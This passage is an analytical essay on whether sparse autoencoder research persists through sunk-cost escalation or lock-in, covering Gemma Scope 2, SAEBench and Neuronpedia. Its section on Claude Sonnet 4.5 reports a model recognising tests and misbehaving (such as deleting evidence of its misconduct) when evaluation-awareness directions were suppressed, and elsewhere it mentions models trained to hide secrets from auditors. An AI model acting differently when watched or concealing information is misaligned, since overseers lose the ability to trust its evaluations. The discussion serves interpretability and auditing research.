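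People's willingness to train their own SAEs is only weak evidence that the method works. They had nothing invested in it beforehand, but training took just 18 minutes and cost a dollar, so trying it didn't require much faith in the method. The significant hypotheses are better evidence that it works.

Every study in the table that used public weights and whose authors are listed includes someone who built Gemma Scope, and Nanda alone worked on four of them. This overlap, shown in the last column, could reflect escalation, but it could also reflect ordinary supervision, because the builders mostly acted as advisers. Ferrando, Cywiński and Kempf did their work in MATS, a training programme for new researchers, and *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* (2025), an early account of Jiang and colleagues' project, names Smith and Nanda as its supervisors. Supervisors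 suggest tools they know well, whether or not they feel any need to justify the investment in them.

These papers' findings are also hard to explain as escalation. Builders of Gemma Scope co-wrote papers finding that simple prompts extract secrets better than SAEs do and that SAEs barely help in audits. Nanda helped write the most favourable study of data analysis, then started the project that found a plain language model about as good, and the two papers came out only two months apart. Jiang and colleagues also relied on Goodfire's weights, although two of them had worked on Gemma Scope. One test for honouring a sunk cost is whether people would use the same kind of tool if someone else had paid for it, and this team used one that Goodfire had paid for.

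None of this rules out a weaker attachment to SAEs in general rather than to particular weights. People who have spent years on a method, and their students, will naturally think of it when a new problem comes up. That would count as lock-in, and the table doesn't let us distinguish it from a sound judgement that SAEs were worth trying.

### When cheap trials mislead

When trials are easy to run, they produce false successes as well as real ones. Suppose researchers try SAEs on 40 tasks where SAEs have no advantage, and call it a success when a statistical test favours SAEs at the 5% level. On average, 40 × 0.05 = 2 tasks will pass by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. If researchers publish only the successes, readers will see a couple of promising applications and no sign of the other 38 attempts.

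False successes become more common if people also try several of a suite's layers, widths and levels of sparsity. With five independent tries per task, the chance of a false success on each task rises to 1 − 0.95⁵, about 23%, and the average number of false successes rises to nine. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the tries aren't fully independent and the true average would probably be between two and nine.

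The problem remains even if SAEs are better at some tasks. Suppose they are better at 4 of the 40 tasks and a test detects a real advantage 80% of the time. That gives 3.2 real successes on average, plus 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 false ones, so over a third of the successes would be false. Free weights tend to make this fraction larger, because people who would try only the most promising tasks if they had to pay for training might as well try unpromising ones when they can download an SAE.

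Researchers can correct for this within a single paper. Movva and colleagues tested 20 hypotheses at a time, so they required each to pass at the 0.25% significance level instead of 5%. Nobody can do the same for the whole field, because nobody knows how many attempts failed. Repeating the successes on new data works better. If each of the two lucky successes had to pass another independent test at the 5% level, an average of 0.1 would pass. Free weights make these repeats easy too, though a repeat is less likely to get published.

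Statistics can't help when a result is real but the researcher misinterprets it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes how this happens. Texts in which a model reasons step by step often contain words such as "wait", and ordinary texts rarely do. A latent that responds only to "wait" will separate the two kinds of text very well and look like a latent for reasoning, however many texts the researcher collects.

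The work on secrets had a similar history. An early version, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), had a model give hints about a secret word without saying it, and found both SAEs and simple prompting effective at revealing the word. Cywiński and colleagues later realised that such narrow training had left traces of the secret throughout the model's activations, which made methods that look inside the model seem unrealistically good. They therefore added ten times as much unrelated chat data to the training. SAEs still helped when the model gave hints, but when it could refuse to answer, almost no method revealed the secret word.

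Another useful check is to compare an SAE with a partly random dictionary, because the two performed similarly in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, even when probes used five latents instead of one.

### Rivals without an up-front cost

Senthooran Rajamanoharan, of DeepMind's team, raised a more basic doubt about discovery in a reply to Marks in March 2025. He thought SAEs could be useful for generating hypotheses, as clustering algorithms are, but that it was unclear whether they were better than the alternatives. Some alternatives don't need access to a model's internals, and some don't require "paying a large up-front cost".

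Simple methods had already matched some of the early successes of SAEs. Marks noted that searching the training data by meaning had been a good substitute for SAEs in an auditing exercise his team ran. Smith and colleagues had used SAEs to find misleading clues in their data, but Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary linear probe.

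The up-front cost of training an SAE is easy to overlook when someone else has paid it. Jiang and colleagues found that language models cost two to eight times as much as SAEs. They counted the tokens each method processes, including those needed to improve the SAE's labels, but not what Goodfire spent on training the SAE, which matters to anyone deciding whether to build another.

Rajamanoharan's objection is weaker for data analysis, because the reader model doesn't have to be the model that wrote the text. A single SAE can analyse the output of any chatbot, including ones released years later. Old weights therefore lose value much more slowly than they do in research on the models themselves, and their builders can spread the cost of training over many projects. The objection is also weaker for hypothesis generation, because its SAEs cost so little to train.

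His point applies most strongly to looking inside a new model, which requires training new SAEs first. An auditor with a method like Kempf and colleagues' can start on the day a company releases a model, even if the weights are secret. But such methods use only what the model writes. One of the models in that study had learned to assume its user was a woman, but the assumption almost never showed in its answers, and neither method found it. The SAE method had no advantage there because it too used only the answers.

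Rajamanoharan still thinks interpretability is worth pursuing because he expects that methods which only read a model's output may not always be enough. If he is right, the up-front investment could eventually prove worthwhile in audits of models that hide things well. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to create such models by training some harder not to confess, but the SAE was of little use on those either.

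## Why Gemma Scope 2 was released after the setback

Free weights take so little effort to use that their popularity is weak evidence that sunk costs influence anyone. Google DeepMind, however, had to pay to train Gemma Scope 2, and it released the suite almost nine months after its interpretability team announced that it would put less work into SAEs. If past investment led anyone to spend more on SAEs, this release should provide evidence of it.

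### The order of events

All six people who wrote the technical paper for Gemma Scope 2, the larger suite, had also signed the March 2025 post *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Google releases Gemma 3 |
| 26 March 2025 | Smith and colleagues announce the step back from SAE research |
| 16 September 2025 | Date on the Gemma Scope 2 technical paper |
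| 1 December 2025 | The team publishes its strategy essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* |
| 19 December 2025 | The company blog announces Gemma Scope 2 |
| 22 December 2025 | The researchers post their own announcement |

The technical paper cites work from October, so the team was still editing it after September. In late January, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that the weights were final but Neuronpedia was still adding labels for some models.

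The release of Gemma Scope 2 was technically consistent with the March post, in which Smith and colleagues had stepped back only from fundamental research on SAEs. But they had also suggested looking for much cheaper ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality, and a suite several times larger than the first is hard to reconcile with that suggestion.

### Three accounts of the purpose

In the technical paper, McDougall and colleagues say they built the suite in response to a "surge of recent work" that used SAEs to study how models work and to trace the circuits behind multi-step behaviour. They say they were also encouraged by the research outsiders had done with the first suite.

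The paper ends with a list of open problems, which the researchers say reflects how their views on SAEs had changed over the previous year. They were interested in large-scale circuit analysis and in debugging strange behaviour, and less excited about new SAE designs. They also invite readers to look for faults in the tools, by finding practical tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines and by studying how much SAEs miss and whether it matters.

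In the opening summary of *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the researchers repeat that their team has deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs, link to the reasons, and say they hope the suite will still be useful to the community.

On the company blog, McDougall and colleagues are much more ambitious. They look forward to people using the suite to audit AI agents and to develop defences against jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They call it the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab, and they don't mention the step back. They also suggest that such tools might explain behaviour like that of C2S Scale, a model that helped find a possible new route to treating cancer, but concede that they didn't train Gemma Scope 2 on that model.

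These accounts are compatible, because a team can think a method deserves less research and still believe that ready-made copies would help other people. But someone who read only the blog wouldn't learn that the builders thought the field had over-invested in the method.

### What was new in the suite

Gemma Scope 2 is much better suited to tracing computations than the first suite, which consisted mostly of SAEs. The sets that cover every layer have 8 transcoders for every 12 SAEs, with a total of about 3,000 transcoders across all the models.

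Transcoders make tracing easier because they replace a complicated step with a simple one. If a researcher holds the model's attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder latent on a later one is linear, so the researcher can calculate it by multiplying and adding. Half of the transcoders also have what McDougall and colleagues call a skip connection:

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_skip x

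Here x is the layer's input, ŷ is the predicted output and f contains the latents' activations. The last term models the linear part of the layer's computation, so the latents only have to represent the rest. Adding this term reduced the prediction error.

The team used cross-layer transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show the latents that contributed to the model's choice of the next token. These transcoders needed fewer latents than ordinary ones to account for the same share of the influence on that choice, as Anthropic had also found. But the team trained them only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. On the company blog, the team describes coverage up to 27 billion parameters as essential for studying behaviour that appears only in large models. Researchers who want to trace such behaviour have to use ordinary transcoders, which are less effective.

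Some of the other improvements came from the March post. In it, Smith and colleagues recommended the method the team later used to make SAEs for the chat models. They also described Matryoshka training, which the new suite uses, as promising because it reduced feature absorption, a fault in which a more specific latent activates in place of a general one on some examples.

The March post also described a penalty on latents that activate very often, because these tend to be hard to interpret. A reader objected that the penalty might just split them into smaller pieces that were no clearer. A team member agreed that this was plausible and said they would probably have checked it more if they had been continuing with SAE work. So at least one person on the team doesn't seem to have expected in March to train another suite. Gemma Scope 2 includes a modified version of the penalty.

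### What the team thought SAEs were good for

The December strategy essay gives the fullest account of the team's opinion. Google DeepMind says the team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and made "significant tactical errors". It had measured progress by how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity, but nobody knew what somewhat more accurate reconstruction would allow people to do. The team says it learned far more from proxy tasks (measurable tasks chosen to track progress towards a larger goal), such as its test on harmful requests.

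The essay cites three results as evidence that SAEs are good for discovery: the latents for known and unknown names, the extraction of a model's hidden goal, and the finding that a model plans ahead. The team thinks researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for it. Nanda made the point more bluntly the day after the essay came out, in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He said SAEs were "actually pretty great" at suggesting explanations nobody expected, but for known concepts they lost to "dumb things like steering vectors and linear probes".

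The main example in both the essay and the talk is Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. Before releasing it, Anthropic put it in 100 invented situations where it could misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. It never did, but more than 80% of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to real use. According to Google DeepMind, when Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The DeepMind team says that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier.

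SAEs play a larger part in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's report on the model. Researchers trained one SAE on the middle layer and used it to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On several tests of misbehaviour, latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had grown most. The researchers then suppressed 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were SAE latents, and four came from pairs of prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

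Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention being tested less often. Suppressing some of them also raised the rate of misbehaviour from zero to between 1% and 9%, while suppressing ten random SAE directions did not. The result varied by test, and misbehaviour stayed at zero in a set of situations about financial crime. In longer simulated conversations, two directions stood out because suppressing them caused several kinds of worrying behaviour. One was the SAE latent for fake or suspicious content, and the other came from the pair of prompts about fictional and real scenarios.

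The comparison of the two methods wasn't controlled, because Anthropic adjusted the steering strengths by trial and error and standardized the length of only the SAE directions. Still, a vector made from two sentences of text worked at least roughly as well as one that required training an SAE, which supports the DeepMind team's point about the resources SAEs require. The SAE was more useful for showing what had changed during training, although the model's own remarks about tests had already suggested the same change. Anthropic also needed only one SAE, for one layer, rather than a suite.

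The steering result may not generalise. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that when Anthropic tried both kinds of direction on a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, misbehaviour hardly changed. Hua, who has worked on similar experiments, suspects changes in training had made that model rely less on thoughts of being tested. If so, the weaker result doesn't count against either method.

The essay also gives advice on choosing methods that applies to the new suite. Google DeepMind advises researchers to start with the simplest method that might work, but adds that what counts as simple depends on what they already have. Attribution graphs should be "a standard tool" for someone who has trained cross-layer transcoders and can easily make the graphs. This is a good reason to use such transcoders once they exist, but it justifies building them only if enough people will benefit to cover the cost.

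### Was it escalation?

The circumstances resemble those in which Barry Staw expected people to escalate their commitment. Most of the team had helped build the first suite, and after getting bad news about the method, they spent more on it. They also tested the new suite mainly in the way the strategy essay calls a mistake. The technical paper reports reconstruction error, sparsity, how well labels predict activity and the size of attribution graphs, but it doesn't compare SAEs with probes or prompts on any practical task.

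The researchers' stated beliefs fit the sunk-cost explanation less well. In Arkes and Blumer's airline experiment, people who had already invested were more optimistic about the plane. DeepMind's researchers kept describing SAEs as overrated while they prepared the new suite, and linked to their own negative results when they announced it. They could have invested more without being optimistic, but people protecting an investment don't usually publicize the evidence against it.

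Who was personally responsible is also less clear than it appears from the list of authors. McDougall and colleagues state that Callum McDougall did most of the work on the project, and McDougall is the only person who signed the March post but not the first Gemma Scope paper. Neel Nanda, who led the team through both suites, gave advice and mentorship. Nobody has said publicly who approved the spending.

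One innocent explanation is that the team had already done most of the work and published it. This explains the December release well, because the training was over by then and posting the weights took little effort, so releasing them made sense even if the team regretted having trained them. But it doesn't explain why the team went ahead with the training. Gemma 3 came out in the same month as the March post, so most of the training probably happened after the step back, unless the team had the model well before the public did.

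### Users, circuits and publicity

The researchers say they released Gemma Scope 2 to serve existing users, and later work shows that the demand was real. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether automatic labels hold up across languages and rewordings. It uses Gemma Scope 2 because the aim was to check tools that practitioners actually use, and it analyses every layer of three Gemma 3 models, which only a full suite allows. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses the suite's transcoders for four sizes of Gemma 3 and concludes that many transcoder latents are "neurons in disguise". *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* also relies on the suite. The first two papers examine the tools themselves, as the list of open problems had invited people to do. This work is useful, but some of it is needed only because the tools exist.

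This explanation also has to account for why the team released free weights, which draw more people to SAEs, when it thought the field had over-invested in them. The release is consistent with that view if the waste lay in many groups trying to improve SAEs, and if a shared suite saves others from training their own. The team doesn't make that argument in any of its three announcements, or compare the suite with other uses of the same resources, such as creating labelled datasets for probes.

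Interest in circuits is a stronger reason because it rested on new evidence. Anthropic's papers on tracing a model's reasoning with cross-layer transcoders appeared at about the same time as the March post, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan praised them in the discussion below it. The experiments that had disappointed the team tested how well a known concept could be detected, which is a different task from tracing how a model reaches an answer. If this interest drove the release, Gemma Scope 2 was largely a new product.

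The team's own doubts weaken that case. In March, Smith and colleagues had written that transcoders and crosscoders, like SAEs, were unlikely to transform interpretability soon. In December, Google DeepMind repeated that they had similar strengths and weaknesses to SAEs. SAEs still make up more than half of the sets that cover every layer, so an interest in circuits explains only part of what the team built.

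Reputation is an obvious motive to suspect, but it is hard to test. The blog's claim to the largest release and its digression into cancer research read like publicity, but a company blog would probably promote any release this way, whatever the reason for building it. In the strategy essay, Google DeepMind denies that the team changed direction to prove itself useful to Google, and says the team has a lot of freedom to choose its work. This is the team's own account, and it is about the change of strategy rather than the suite.

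Circuit research and existing users together seem to be the most likely reasons for wanting a new suite. They don't explain why it had to be so large, with several versions of nearly everything. Habit or attachment to the earlier work may partly explain that.

Google hasn't said when it committed the computing power for Gemma Scope 2, which is the most useful missing fact. If it did so before 26 March, the team may just have carried out an old plan, but if it did so afterwards, the team chose to build the suite knowing about the negative results. Google also hasn't published the amount of computing, though it did for the first suite.

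Google does not appear to have built a third suite, which also counts somewhat against escalation. A team unwilling to abandon its earlier investment would probably have built one for Gemma 4, but Google's page for those models listed none in June 2026. Neuronpedia lists SAEs for Gemma 4, dated May 2026, but they come from Decode Research, which runs the website.

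## How benchmarks, teaching and platform funding keep a method in use

People outside Google were able to make SAEs for Gemma 4 without the company's help because they already had the software, the skills and a website to host them. A method can last this way even among researchers who never invested in it. If the standard tests, course exercises and public websites were all designed for SAEs, using an SAE is the easiest way to start a project. This lock-in could continue after any one company decides to stop working on SAEs.

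### Benchmarks for SAEs only

A benchmark scores every entrant on the same fixed set of tests. The main one for SAEs, *SAEBench*, first appeared in December 2024, a few months before DeepMind stepped back from SAE research. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics. Testing one SAE takes an hour or two on a gaming graphics card.

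Karvonen and colleagues had a good reason to build their benchmark. They found that more accurate reconstruction, the usual measure of progress, didn't reliably lead to better results on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, for instance, were slightly worse at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity. Google later used that design in Gemma Scope 2.

But a benchmark like this also gives newcomers a ready-made question to publish on, which is whether their SAE scores higher than the last one. The answer matters only if SAEs are worth using. The benchmark is poorly suited to test that because most of its metrics need a list of latents, so they can't score methods such as prompting.

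Karvonen and colleagues include some outside comparisons. They acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks, and say they kept those tasks to cover a wider range of abilities. On the test of editing one fact without changing others, they give a supervised method's score of 0.87 as a ceiling. For probing, however, their main text compares SAEs with a few single neurons, which every SAE beat easily. An ordinary linear probe, which reads all the neurons at once, is a much stronger baseline.

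The rankings are less dependable than they look. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran the tests five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. One of the metrics, targeted probe perturbation, switches off the latents most tied to one category, such as a profession, and checks whether only that category's detector gets worse. With 50 latents switched off, the SAE scored 0.094 on average, but the scores of two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.083 for a single run of each to show which was better.

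Chanin also tracked SAEs' scores during training. At some settings, scores on this metric and a similar one called spurious correlation removal fell over time, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin advises against using either metric. Matryoshka SAEs had done best on five metrics, including these two.

In another test, Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs, three times each. Only 7 of 34 metrics separated the SAEs with confidence, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. On several of the other metrics, a different SAE won in each of the three rounds, so a researcher who ran only one round would have reported a winner largely by chance. SAEBench now includes the 113 probing tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues' critical study, and the metric that uses them is the most reliable apart from reconstruction.

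Chanin writes that the losses to supervised baselines highlight "the need for better SAE architectures", and concludes from the audit that the field needs better SAE benchmarks. Both may be true, but someone with no commitment to SAEs could respond to the same losses by working on something else. *CE-Bench* (2025) has already introduced a second benchmark just for SAEs, and checked its rankings against those of SAEBench. However, Chanin does not seem to be protecting SAEBench. Chanin works at Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, and helped write SAEBench, but still published a paper against two of its metrics.

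Label scores have a similar problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2026) found that SAEs can get high label scores even on a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. The paper recommends that researchers routinely include such models for comparison.

Researchers disagree about whether benchmarks entrench old methods. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic have argued that interpretability is too young for fixed metrics, partly because people might refine old ideas to raise their scores instead of trying new ones. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who helped create AxBench, shares that worry but thinks the lack of benchmarks is also harmful. He argues that without them, popular groups get attention whatever they do, and an outsider with a strange idea has no way to get noticed. Each argument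 seems right about a different kind of benchmark. AxBench compared SAEs with prompting and fine-tuning on the same tasks, and SAEs did worst. SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with each other, so it can help researchers improve SAEs but is unlikely to lead them to replace SAEs with another method.

### Courses, software and supervisors

The evidence on teaching is thinner and mostly concerns individuals. LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* page, a collection of forum posts, includes SAE exercises that Callum McDougall published in November 2023, before any of the large open suites existed. McDougall has also written much of the teaching material for ARENA, a training course for technical work on AI safety whose interpretability exercises cover SAEs. McDougall later wrote software for displaying latents, which Neuronpedia adopted, worked on SAEBench's labelling test, and did most of the work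 on Gemma Scope 2.

Adam Karvonen followed a similar path. He published a beginner's explanation of SAEs in June 2024, introduced SAEBench with his colleagues six months later, and has since put SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models on Neuronpedia. People who learn a skill well tend to teach it and look for the next project that needs it, which can explain both careers without assuming that anyone was defending a past investment.

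SAELens and Neuronpedia make SAEs convenient for beginners. A student can find something curious to investigate the day they start, whereas a probe requires them to choose a property and collect labelled examples first.

These tools also share an owner. Neuronpedia's donation page, *Decode*, raises money for both Neuronpedia and SAELens, and three of the five people who contributed equally to SAEBench were at Decode Research. The three tools work well together, which helps students who use them all but makes it harder for other methods to compete.

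Potts recalls often meeting junior researchers who thought SAEs were the only conceivable approach to interpretability. Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the method's popularity to Neel Nanda's charisma and the many enthusiastic young people Nanda was mentoring. These are personal impressions, and there seem to be no published figures on what ARENA's students go on to study. Supervisors can also lead people away from a method. Nanda's team now advises researchers to try the simplest method first, which will often mean starting with a prompt or a probe.

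### Fewer posts, more papers

If researchers kept using SAEs only on their merits, or only because the weights were free, the bad news of March 2025 should have reduced new work on them, at least for a while. It did in some places but not in others.

The LessWrong page lists about 100 posts from the year before DeepMind's announcement of 26 March 2025 and about 30 from the year after. Older posts have had more time to be tagged, which may explain some of the drop, but the drop is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

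Academic papers went the other way. Lamsiyah and colleagues sorted the 138 studies in their review by year and main topic. Two of the topics, dictionary design and feature methodology, cover work on SAEs themselves. Studies on the other topics mainly use SAEs to examine subjects such as language, reasoning or safety.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 12 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies in the review | 1 | 18 | 53 | 66 |
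| Mainly about SAEs themselves | 1 | 9 | 25 | 26 |
| Share | – | 50% | 47% | 39% |

Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that these figures describe the studies they chose, not the field's growth. They concentrated on work from 2024 onwards and counted a 2024 preprint presented at a 2025 conference as a 2025 paper. The figures therefore lag behind the research, and some of the 2025 papers must describe work finished before the setback. That delay can't explain much by late 2026.

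Mechanistic interpretability as a whole was also growing. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted 100 papers on the subject at five leading AI conferences in 2025, 3.7 times as many as the year before. The total number of papers at those conferences rose by only 38%. The number of SAE papers could therefore have multiplied even as their share of interpretability papers fell.

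The two trends probably reflect different groups of people. The early enthusiasts and DeepMind's own team discussed SAEs on LessWrong, and they heard the bad news first. Academic researchers in language processing came later, when software, weights and benchmarks were already available. Lock-in could explain their adoption of the method, but so could their having found good uses for it. The falling share of work about SAEs themselves slightly favours the second explanation, because lock-in alone would more likely lead people to keep refining the tool than to apply it to new subjects. The fastest growth was in speech and multimodal models, which went from 1 study in 2025 to 11 in 2026. Text analysis, which includes some of the most promising discovery work, fell from 5 to 2, though the numbers are too small to read much into.

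### A website that changed methods

Neuronpedia is a good test of lock-in because it has outlasted one favoured method and may be outlasting another. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 Small, with data and code from OpenAI. Lin's *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025) describes an early experiment in which members of the public explained neurons by playing a game with pixel art, collectibles, leaderboards and a shop. Players submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

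Lin closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one part of one research question. He rebuilt the site for researchers who used SAEs, with advice from Joseph Bloom, who had just trained SAEs on every layer of GPT-2 Small. Lin and Bloom said they were cautiously optimistic about the method and hoped the site would help people find out quickly if SAEs turned out to be bad.

When Lin released the site's code on 31 March 2025, the site's public data covered 11 models and over 60 million latents and other concepts. Lin had decided on the release two months earlier, so it wasn't a response to DeepMind's announcement, which came five days before the release. He jokingly gave a new kind of sparse coder, the "Sparse PuppyEncoder", as an example of what outsiders might now add, which suggests that he expected the next method to be a relative of the SAE.

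Neuronpedia's early additions stayed close to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For example, it added a viewer for attribution graphs, which rely on transcoders, a close relative of SAEs. But by October 2026, only three of the nine projects featured on its front page were SAE suites or tests of SAEs. Two were tools for tracing circuits, and the other four came from different lines of research. One of those four, the Assistant Axis, is a direction in a model's activations that tracks how closely the model keeps to its assistant character. Another is a browser for attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens.

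The two newest tools at the top of the page both come from Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder translates a model's activations into text. Like any autoencoder, it is trained to compress its input and rebuild it, but its compressed version is a written description instead of an SAE's list of active latents. Nobody needs to label the description, but it may be wrong even if it is fluent. The Jacobian lens is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues created the lens and use it to look for a "global workspace" in language models, a term from psychology for a small store of information that many separate processes can use.

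### Early money troubles

Neuronpedia is free to use, so it depends on grants. The first came from Austin Chen, who gave $2,500 through Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects. Chen meant it as a reward for the working demonstration Lin had already built, which he guessed would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the open market. A potential supporter enjoyed the game but couldn't see how naming neurons would help AI safety.

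According to Neuronpedia's Manifund page, its money had run out by 9 February 2024, and Lin was paying the bills himself while working more than 70 hours a week and doing all the programming. He asked for $250,000 to cover a year. Of that, $36,000 to $60,000 would go on servers and databases, and most of the rest on taxes, contractors and his own living costs. Running such a site therefore costs much more in labor than in computing.

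Lin rewrote the appeal for the new direction, describing a platform for interpretability researchers, "especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders", and promising two reports, each with three case studies of how Neuronpedia had sped up research. Such a promise puts mild pressure on a platform to show uptake. Case studies are better evidence than download counts, because somebody has to have learned something, but they still give a platform a reason to look for users who will say it helped them.

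The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from advanced technology, then paid for a year. Neuronpedia's listed supporters now also include Open Philanthropy, Anthropic, Manifund and AISTOF, an AI safety fund. Open Philanthropy also helped pay for SAEBench. Anthropic staff or members of its fellowship programme made five of the nine featured projects. Anthropic publishes a large share of the field's new tools, so an up-to-date site would feature many of them even without Anthropic's funding.

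Lin turned to SAEs in 2024, at about the time the money ran out and when interest in SAEs was growing quickly, so funding may have influenced the change. This doesn't cast doubt on Lin's stated reason, that the game helped too few researchers, because a site that helps more researchers is also easier to fund. Lin gave up a finished game with thousands of contributions, which doesn't fit the idea that dependence on users keeps a platform attached to an old method. Needing users seems to make a platform follow what researchers currently want, so it will strengthen a popular method while interest lasts and then help the next one.

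### What carried over

Each change of method was easier because much of the site didn't depend on the old one.

| Part of Neuronpedia | What happened as methods changed |
|---|---|
| Hosting, links and programming interface | Continued to serve each new method |
| Pages showing the texts that activate an entry most | Worked for neurons and then for latents |
| Search | Extended from latents to other concepts and vectors |
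| Steering | Works with latents and with any vector a user supplies |
| Written labels | The software for writing them stayed useful, but each new dictionary needed new labels |
| The game | Closed in early 2024 |
| Viewer for circuit graphs | Newly built, since nothing earlier would do |

The programming interface lets other software use the site's functions directly. It opened in March 2024, at the height of interest in SAEs, but doesn't depend on them.

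Search and steering carried over because neurons, latents and steering vectors can each give a single number for every token, so the same page can rank texts by that number. Each also corresponds to a direction that the site can add to a model's activations. When Wu and colleagues brought AxBench to the site, Lin's team could use much of what it already had, and it added a way to browse and search AxBench's concepts, which came from labelled examples rather than an SAE.

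A circuit graph instead shows the effects that many latents had on one another on a single prompt. It needs a diagram and has no single number for ranking texts. A natural language autoencoder writes a new description for each activation, so it has no fixed list of entries to search or label. Neuronpedia could reuse its servers, accounts and audience for these tools, but little of what made it good for SAEs.

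Lin says the team opened its code partly because it had been doing most of this adaptation itself and was too small to build something new for every research group. Outside researchers can now write the parts specific to their own method and use Neuronpedia for the rest. In August 2026 the team introduced interp-engine, a general tool for running models and examining their internals. The team would have had less reason to build it if it had expected SAEs to remain its main work.

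### Open to every method

SAEs are no longer at the top of Neuronpedia's front page, but they still make up about 20 of the 26 releases listed below the featured ones. These include new SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Chanin trained the SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and the smaller Olmo model. Bartosz Cywiński, who led the study of models with secrets, trained those for the larger Olmo model.

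This is close to what lock-in predicts for models without free weights, though training a few SAEs is a far less expensive way to persist than Google's. The new SAEs also make Neuronpedia more useful to people who want to study current models, and some of them may have good reasons to want an SAE.

Keeping old SAEs available costs very little. The site holds a little over five terabytes of data, which would cost roughly $115 a month to store at a common cloud price of about $23 per terabyte per month. By comparison, Lin budgeted $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and databases in 2024. Running models live for steering and tests costs more, but the same servers can support other methods on the same model. Leaving the files in place can be justified without a strong belief in SAEs, and removing them would make old results harder to check.

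A site like this weakens lock-in for its owners, who can survive the decline of any one method. It also makes switching easier for researchers, because new tools appear on a site they already know. It has less effect on what a newcomer tries first. Neuronpedia lets people search over 50 million latents and vectors, most of which come from SAEs. Someone who types in a concept will probably get an SAE latent, even if a probe would detect the concept better. The site could reduce this bias by showing a simple baseline beside each result, such as a direction computed from a few labelled examples. It already hosts the AxBench concepts, so this would take some work but no new technology.

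### Did the field overcorrect?

Garriga-Alonso thinks many researchers have given up SAEs too quickly, whereas the worry about lock-in assumes that they are giving them up too slowly. He says people now tell him that SAEs don't work and imply that he should do something else, which he calls an overcorrection.

His case rests partly on what SAEs can already do. Many latents make no sense to a human reader, but a good portion do, and tests like those in SAEBench show that single latents predict many simple concepts well. Researchers can also study circuits despite poor reconstruction by adding an "error" node that holds everything the SAE missed. If that node matters for a behaviour, they know the latents don't explain it, and if it doesn't, they can trust the circuit more. They can detect some failures this way, but they still don't learn what the missing part means.

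Garriga-Alonso also thinks critics have blamed SAEs for the faults of other tools. He reads the work of Heap and colleagues mainly as evidence that automatic labelling is still bad, and expects it to improve as language models write more specific descriptions. That is plausible for the labels, but it wouldn't explain why Gemma Scope's reconstructions lost information about harmful intent, since that experiment used no labels.

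He also argues that researchers have left obvious improvements untried. For example, an SAE could use earlier tokens to decide which latents should be active, or reinforcement learning could reward useful choices of latents. The basic assumption that concepts are directions might also be wrong, and a better account of how models store concepts could lead to better dictionaries. Trying these ideas on one layer of a small model would take little compute and would not require another suite.

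Potts agrees that the field handled its change of mind badly, but he criticizes SAEs much more strongly. He says interpretability became almost synonymous with them between May 2024, when Golden Gate Claude appeared, and DeepMind's announcement in March 2025. In August 2024 he warned publicly that SAEs had no record of practical success that justified neglecting the alternatives. He complains that people gave negative results little weight until influential insiders accepted them, and that opinion then swung abruptly, as if the limits of one tool made the whole field useless.

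Potts also criticises the method itself. Training an SAE to use fewer active latents makes the result easier to read but less faithful to the model. More than one SAE could have no reconstruction error, so even the latents of such an SAE might not be the model's own concepts. Researchers adjust the settings until the latents look sensible, which brings human expectations into a method that people recommend for being free of them. If a concept doesn't appear, researchers can find out whether the model lacks it or the SAE missed it only by changing the SAE and training again. Potts estimates that the computing for Gemma Scope alone would cost over $200,000, enough to train at least thousands of small supervised models.

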